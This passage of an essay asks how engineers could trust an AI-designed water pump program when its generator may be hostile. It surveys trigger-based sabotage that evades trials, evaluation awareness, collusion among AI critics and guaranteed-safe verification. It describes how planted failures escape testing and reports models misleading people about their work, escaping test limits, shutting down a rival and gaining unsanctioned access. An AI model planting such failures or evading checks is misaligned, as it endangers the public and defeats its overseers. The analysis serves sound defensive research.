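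However, resets don't expose Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway's design, which started this line of research. Their program keeps a count to track which bit of the key to leak next. It encrypts the message with real random numbers, then uses a secret function to calculate one bit from the result. If this bit doesn't match the key bit, the program encrypts the message again with new random numbers, up to a set number of times. Two runs from the same state produce different encrypted messages that both look random, and Hodges and Stebila prove that resets don't usefully help the tester. A later version of the program keeps no state.

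Resets can therefore catch a program that uses stored information where it should use randomness, but they won't catch every program with a memory. They also require fresh randomness after each reset, because even a program that properly uses randomness would repeat itself if its random-number generator were part of the saved state.

Even so, a tester who can reset programs makes the designer's job harder. Two of the exposed designs reveal a key after two or three intercepted transmissions and run about as fast as honest programs. The original attack that survives resets needs 128 transmissions for a 128-bit key and takes at least seven times as long to encrypt. The stateless version needs about 700 transmissions and takes at least twice as long. A tester who measures running times, as Freund did with his logins, might notice either attack.

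Restarting a program during its trial can hide a time bomb, because the restart may reset the counter that triggers it. Engineers would do better to save the program's state after a month on the test rig and run a thousand different continuations from there.

### Why an agent can be easier to test

Testers already use copies, resets and reordered questions, so a generator can plan for them. It can write a program that ignores its own history and fails only when it receives one long cheat code. Testing a thousand copies wouldn't reveal this failure unless one of them received the code. New methods of choosing inputs could all miss the same code, so their chances of success wouldn't be independent.

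A hostile agent might be easier to provoke during testing than a fixed artifact. It has to use judgement to recognize opportunities to do harm, so it would probably respond to many different ones. For example, testers could offer it what looks like unsupervised control of a water main. The offer would have to be convincing, but it wouldn't have to contain an exact trigger, such as a particular 128-bit number.

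People can also ask an agent why it opened a valve, compare its answer with what it told somebody else, and read its written reasoning. It may lie, but every question gives it another chance to contradict itself. The pump program can't answer questions about its purpose. It might contain a rule for shutting the valves but no record of why the generator wrote that rule. The company could question the generator, but might not get honest answers.

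### Cases in between

Reordering the readings is a weak test of the pump program because the program has to remember earlier readings, so even an honest version should give different answers when their order changes. Resets still work if they cover everything the program can write to, which includes more than its files. The program could leave a valve open slightly wider than necessary, then read the valve's position after the engineers restored its files. The engineers would also need to return the rig to its earlier state, and they can't undo wear.

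Updates defeat a trial in a simpler way, by replacing the program that passed it. A trial of version 4 provides little evidence about version 5 if a hostile generator wrote both. The generator may also have seen how the company tested version 4, so a program with monthly updates can adapt twelve times a year. The company can treat each update as a new artifact and read the changes, which may be only a few hundred lines. But it should also test the complete program again, because new code may cause a failure only in combination with code that has been there for years.

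A program that calls a remote service can defeat nearly all the tests. Suppose the pump program sends its readings to the supplier's server and receives valve settings in return. A thousand copies would contact the same server, which could detect that somebody was running a thousand tests. Resetting the program wouldn't reset the server, and an engineer who took the program apart would find only the code that sends the request. The engineers could record the server's replies and play them back, but this would test the program only on those replies.

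Even a service that only supplies data lets outsiders send a trigger. If the program downloads weather forecasts, a particular rainfall figure with enough decimal places could be the trigger.

Some artifacts contain a trained model whose weights stay the same after delivery. Testers can copy and reset such an artifact, but they usually learn little from reading its weights. The model may also recognize a test rig that its designer never described to it, depending partly on its inputs. A network that receives two pressure readings has little evidence of a test, whereas a language model that reads the operators' emails might find engineers discussing the trial. If the model keeps training in service, or keeps notes that it reads later, the company should test it as an agent.

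Several artifacts from one generator can also work together. Suppose the generator wrote both the company's leak detector and its pump program. Each could behave well alone and do harm only after detecting the other on the network. Testing them separately would never reveal this. Twenty such artifacts form 190 pairs and over a million combinations, so the company should at least test the combination it plans to install.

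Comparing two programs from the same generator is weak evidence too, because both can give the same wrong answer. The theory of two provers allows for this. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but they can't communicate during the questioning, and the checker has an exact definition of what it is verifying. To prevent provers from signalling to each other through the timing of their messages, Babai and colleagues fix the sender, recipient and time of every message in advance. The water company could similarly use a trusted device that passes on one message from each program every second, or a blank one if the program has sent nothing.

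### Agents that recognize an evaluation

Language models can often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of conversations and agent work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models questions about the records, such as whether the person making the request already seemed to know what a good answer would look like. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random record of real use. Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. In all three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

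These models were answering a direct question, so the scores don't show how often they would notice a test unprompted or change their behaviour because of it. To tell whether a model has noticed a test, developers usually read its written reasoning, where it may remark that it seems to be in one. These remarks may be becoming a less reliable sign. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by AISI of two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and version 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the share in which the model spontaneously mentioned being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

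Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect this silent recognition from a model's internal activity. They trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it thought a request was a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. With a prompt reminding it of this role, the model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on one multiple-choice exam and 14.8% of its answers to real users' requests. It was much worse at recognizing some other tests, adding the sign to only 5% of its answers on one set of harmful requests. None of the three families of interpretability methods they tried could reliably predict when the sign would appear, although the researchers consider this an easy case in several respects.

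A model that recognizes a test doesn't always behave differently. In some experiments reviewed by Donnelly and colleagues, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, while another study found small effects at most. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But even the possibility that recognition affects behaviour can undermine a trial. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one advanced model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

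An ordinary pump program can recognize the rig only by a sign that the generator anticipated, such as pressure readings that don't respond when the valves move. If the engineers remove that sign, the program can no longer recognize the rig, but an agent may find another sign, perhaps one that neither its developers nor the engineers have thought of.

### How the cases compare

The table shows how well each of the five methods works if the designer is hostile and the engineers hold everything the supplier can deliver.

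| Artifact | Copy | Reset | Reorder questions | Use later methods | Take apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program without memory | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program with memory | Yes | Yes, including anything it can write to | Weak evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Program with updates | One version only | One version only | One version only | One version only | One version only |
| Program that calls a remote service | Local part only | Local part only | Weak evidence | Service may change first | Local part only |
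| Artifact with a fixed trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has no memory | Yes | Possible, but hard to interpret |
| Artifacts that recognize each other | Yes, as a group | Yes, as a group | Weak evidence | Yes, as a group | Yes, as a group |
| Agent on the company's computers | Yes, if copies can't communicate | Yes, with its notes | Weak evidence | It may have read about them | Possible, but hard to interpret |
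| Agent on the supplier's computers | No | No | Weak evidence | It may have read about them | No |

The company has some control over which row applies. It can order a pump program that works without a network connection, doesn't update itself and keeps all its state in one file. Such a program would be much easier to test, but the engineers would have to test each new version with a security fix and then install it by hand.

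## How the case for trusting an AI-made artifact changes when its designer may be hostile

The water company's argument for installing the pump program has three steps:

1. The program worked throughout its trials.
2. Service will resemble the trials.
3. Therefore, the program will probably work in service.

People accept most machinery on an argument like this, and the argument is usually sound. Its second step is never exactly true. For example, a test rig has a different address from a pumping station, and its clock shows an earlier date. But these differences would make an honest program fail only if it contained a fault that happened to depend on one of them, which is unlikely.

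A hostile designer looks for a difference between the trials and service and makes the failure depend on it. To trust the program because it passed its trials, the engineers would have to know that it can't detect any such difference and that the trials measure every kind of harm. They can hardly ever know this, if only because service comes later. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about testing AI systems, and adds that service can stop resembling the trials without any deceit. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, for example, other drivers may get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

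### What the engineers could rely on instead

The engineers need some other reason to think that the program contains no planted failure, or that a planted failure wouldn't matter much. There are five candidates:

- The generator could not have built one.
- It had no motive to.
- It didn't know the tests.
- Somebody would have caught it.
- The program can do only limited and reversible harm.

A generator's inability to plant hidden failures was a much better reason to trust its artifacts a few years ago. To show that inability, testers would have to ask the generator to plant failures, give it as much help as they could, and find that it still couldn't. Current systems often succeed, and making a pump program break down on a certain date takes only a few extra lines. A generator that didn't succeed might also have held back on purpose. Yudkowsky points out in his list for MIRI that an AI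 that understands its situation can choose what it shows people, including how capable it seems. Anthropic judged that one of its models wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence about it, although earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively hidden what they were doing. Developers have to make this judgement again for every new model, and it will probably get harder to defend.

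Evidence about motive comes from how developers trained the generator, what it does when it seems to be unobserved, and what it writes while reasoning. Moderate evidence suggests that current models don't usually set out to harm the people they work for, since the clearest reports of sabotage come from tests and simulations rather than ordinary work. Some of those reports are still worrying. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe models covertly changing code in simulations. The hostile party could also be a person who tampered with the training data. Anthropic expects narrow behaviours planted this way to be "especially difficult to catch", according to NDTV.

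The company can produce strong evidence that the generator had no advance information about the tests, because this depends mostly on the company's own conduct. It can choose the tests by rolling dice after the program arrives and keep the generator off its network. But even without that information, the generator can write a program that starts failing in 2029 or fails only when it receives a long secret input.

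To show that somebody would have caught a planted failure, the engineers need a detection rate measured against a designer who knew about the detector. Few such figures exist, and some detectors that did well on carelessly placed failures did badly on carefully placed ones. The developer's records of the generator at work may help, if people search all of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records that found three cases in which Claude had gained access to real computer systems during tests. The search had left out one set of records, so it would have missed any incident there, however openly the model had behaved. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, dating from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

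Evidence that the harm is limited and reversible comes mainly from the pumping station. Engineers can inspect a switch that keeps one outlet valve open, and they can practise going back to the old program. Ordinary testing works well on both the switch and the old program, as long as the generator supplied neither. This is probably the strongest evidence available for a pump program. It shows that the station could recover if trusting the program was a mistake, although it doesn't show that the program will work. Such evidence doesn't help with a leaked encryption key, or with damage that nobody notices for years.

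### How one developer combines these reasons

Anthropic published a long argument of this kind in August 2026. Its *Risk Report* assesses, among other dangers, whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. The argument has eight main claims, several of which correspond to the reasons above.

Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* explains these as abilities that a model doesn't show in ordinary tests but may use in particular situations or under strong pressure. Anthropic also claims that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown is very unlikely. It claims that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned only in certain contexts, but rates them as only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if the misalignment were pervasive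 and unknown.

Anthropic gives four reasons for its claim about motive: its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. It considers hidden pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each reason alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

The combined strength of the four grounds depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that, on each ground taken alone, one hostile model in five would look innocent. If the grounds are independent, only one hostile model in 625 would look innocent on all four. But if a model that can hide its motives from one check can hide them from every check, the figure is still one in five. Anthropic's four grounds are different enough that the figure is probably somewhere in between, since a model's skill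 at hiding its motives doesn't change how people trained it.

A water company should worry more about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, because a generator could write sound programs for all its other customers and still sabotage this one. Anthropic claims only that the expected harm from this kind of misalignment is low. It acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. A burst water main would also be far too small to count as a catastrophe, so everything in Anthropic's report could be true even if the pump program contained a planted failure.

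ITmedia reports that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 had misled people about the quality of its work and tried to bypass the limits of its test environment.

Outside reviewers can check such an argument, but only as far as the developer lets them. METR (2026), a review by a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are good evidence that the model doesn't often misbehave, but they are another trial, and Opus 4.6 could have written programs during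 them that were designed to work until 2029 and then fail.

METR had narrower access when it reviewed the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed before publication. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

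### Designs that people can't fully predict

Yudkowsky thinks no method would let people safely check designs from a much more capable system. Such a system is useful, he argues, because it knows things people don't and considers options they would never think of. In his view, people could work out everything an AI's plan would do before carrying it out only if the AI were much weaker than humans in that field. He adds that they couldn't be sure what a plan would do even if it came from a human of their own intelligence who was trying to fool them.

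Yudkowsky's argument is convincing about predicting everything a design will do, but engineers often need to know much less. If a switch keeps one valve open, they know the program can't shut all the valves, even if they don't understand how it chooses its valve settings. The argument is much stronger for something like a new drug, because its effects spread through a body that nobody fully understands and there is no switch to limit them.

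### Several AI systems that check one another

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can use very capable AI systems without trusting any of them. He argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can organise such systems so that they don't collude, and restated the case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). In his scheme, several systems propose designs, others compete to find faults in them, and people choose among the designs. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan and monitor it.

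A deceptive design passes review only if every system able to expose it withholds what it knows. Drexler lists conditions that make such collusion easier: few systems, similar histories and goals, free communication, and repeated decisions whose results the systems can observe. Collusion is fragile when many different systems have opposed goals, communicate little, and each make a single decision, and when one defector is enough to ruin the plan. He argues that developers have practical reasons to build systems this way, since competing proposals and varied critics also produce better answers. He has since stressed that the argument assumes no limit on the systems' intelligence.

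The water company could give the pump program to five AI critics and reward any that found a planted failure. If a critic named the pair of gauge readings that shuts the valves, the engineers wouldn't have to trust its report, because they could enter those readings on the rig and see whether the valves shut. One honest and capable critic would then be enough to expose the failure. Checking would be harder if a critic could only point to suspicious code, and critics rewarded for finding faults would presumably report many that weren't there.

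Yudkowsky replies that sufficiently intelligent systems could reason about one another's code, see that they would all do better by cooperating, and behave like a single agent. People couldn't take part, because they can't reason reliably about such code. He accepts that fairly weak systems might not cooperate, but doubts that they could protect the world from stronger ones. A water company only needs a pump program, so whether weak systems would cooperate matters more to it than whether they could protect the world.

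A more immediate problem is that the systems are similar. Suppose each of the five critics misses 20% of planted failures. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss the same failure about once in 3,125 cases. But if half of each critic's misses come from a gap they all share, perhaps because they were trained on the same textbooks, then all five miss at least 10% of planted failures, and adding a hundred more critics with the same gap wouldn't bring that below 10%. A hostile generator with the same training might be able to exploit that gap every time, even if the critics aren't hostile and don't collude.

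In Knight and Leveson's experiment, human programmers working separately made overlapping mistakes, and AI systems may well be more alike than those programmers. Many are trained on similar text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's output. Using models from five developers is better than running five copies of one model, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

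Developers already rely on AI checkers closely related to the models they check. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the assessment, and the company used Claude to read the 9.2 million records that its wider search had flagged. Claude found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it reports bad behaviour by other Claude models, but weaker evidence of how it would handle behaviour that a Claude model had carefully disguised. Copies don't always side with one another, though. ITmedia describes a test in which several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

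The company could plant failures of its own and record which critics miss the same ones, but this would reveal shared gaps only for the kinds of failure its engineers can think of. Drexler's scheme also assumes that people can control what information reaches each system, which is difficult if the critics can search the internet.

### Proof instead of trials

Dalrymple and colleagues propose *guaranteed safe AI*, in which a system comes with a quantitative guarantee about its effects. The approach has three parts. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A *verifier* produces evidence, ideally a proof that people can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

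For the pump program, the specification might be that pressure in the main never exceeds 10 bar. The world model would contain equations for the pipes, pumps and valves. A proof could then cover every reading and every date, including triggers that nobody thought of. People wouldn't have to trust the AI system that found the proof, because a small checker can verify each step.

This would be a great improvement. The engineers would have to understand some equations about water and a short statement about pressure, but not forty thousand lines of code. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the change with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, whereas better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. (Nobody was designing those bridges to fall down, so the comparison is about accidents.)

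However, the proof guarantees only the properties in its specification. If the specification covers only pressure, the program can still wear out the valves or leak the encryption key.

The world model can also be wrong. Closing a valve in a long pipe causes a pressure surge, which is larger the faster the valve closes. In a three-kilometre main with water moving at a metre a second, closing the valve over 50 seconds adds about 1.2 bar, while closing it within five seconds adds about 12 bar. Suppose the main normally runs at 5 bar, and every valve in the world model takes 50 seconds to close. If a repair crew has since fitted a valve that closes in five seconds, the program can send it a command that the proof allows and raise the pressure to about 17 bar. A hostile generator would look for this kind of gap between the model and the real station.

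Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a model that includes every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. The engineers could assume that any valve might close instantly. This assumption would cover the new valve, but it might also rule out most of the ways the program saves electricity.

An AI system might have to build the world model if the surroundings are too complicated for people to describe. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that a system learns from experience and that people can still analyse formally. The paper is a research plan, but it cites work in which researchers could measure how far a learned model departs from what it represents. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model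 safe, because errors in its observations, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. A hostile generator could build a world model that is wrong about one rare case but predicts well whenever people check it, and people would accept it because it passed its trials.

When a full proof isn't feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper limit on the chance of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. An estimate may be good enough for accidental faults. But if it is still improving when the engineers stop the computation, it could miss a rare trigger that a hostile designer planted.

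### Accepting less than the generator can offer

The company could ask the generator for a simpler design, such as a table that gives the pump speed and valve positions for each pair of gauge readings, instead of forty thousand lines of code. If each gauge has 100 levels, the table has 10,000 entries, and an engineer could check each one for ten seconds and finish in about 28 hours. A table has no clock, no memory and no room for a long cheat code. The engineers would still have to compare neighbouring entries, because settings that alternated from one entry to the next could make the valves open and close constantly.

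The table would be a worse controller because it couldn't detect whether pressure was rising or falling, so it would respond to leaks more slowly. If the full program cut an annual electricity bill of £500,000 by 12% and the table cut it by only 8%, the company would give up £20,000 a year for a design it could read. That seems cheap for one station, but a drug or a new material may have no simple version that works.

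Another way is to keep the generator's idea and throw away its code. Perhaps the program saves electricity by running two pumps slowly where the old one ran a single pump fast. The engineers could write that down and have programmers build a new controller without copying from the original. This would remove any trigger hidden in the code. One programmer finishing 40 lines a day would need 1,000 working days, or about four and a half years, to write 40,000 lines. The programmers would also make new mistakes, and the company would lose any part of the saving that nobody could explain.

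Reimplementation doesn't remove harm that is part of the idea. If the saving depends on moving the valves constantly, the new program will wear them out too. The company might also want to have another AI system do the rewriting, which would be far quicker, but that system could share the first one's faults or motives.

### The same doubt about human suppliers

Human engineers can plant failures too, and some have been dishonest, including engineers at Volkswagen and the person who hid the XZ backdoor. Companies still buy from human engineers all the time, though nobody can prove that a contractor is honest. If companies rejected every artifact whose designer might be hostile, they could hardly buy anything.

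The objection is right that a bare possibility isn't enough. The engineers have to compare the danger of an AI-made program with that of the alternatives, such as a program written by human contractors or an old one that wastes electricity.

Companies trust human suppliers partly for reasons other than trial results. A contractor who sabotaged a water main could go to prison, and would probably need several colleagues to help or fail to notice. People also know from long experience that contractors rarely do such things, and other engineers of similar ability can review the work. When buyers lack such reassurance, they do reject human suppliers. Few armies would buy radios from a country they expected to fight, however well the radios did in tests.

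Legal deterrence partly carries over to AI. A court can't imprison a model, but customers can sue its developer, which gives the developer a reason to look for sabotage. Long experience is a weaker reason for trust with AI, because developers replace their models every few months and a new one may behave differently from the last.

AI suppliers can also fail on a larger scale than human contractors. Suppose 1,000 water companies each hire a different contractor, and each contractor independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being hostile. On average, one company gets a sabotaged program, and there is almost no chance that even ten do. If all 1,000 companies use the same AI system, and it has the same one in 1,000 chance of being hostile, the average is still one, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that every company gets a sabotaged program. Those programs could all fail on the same day.
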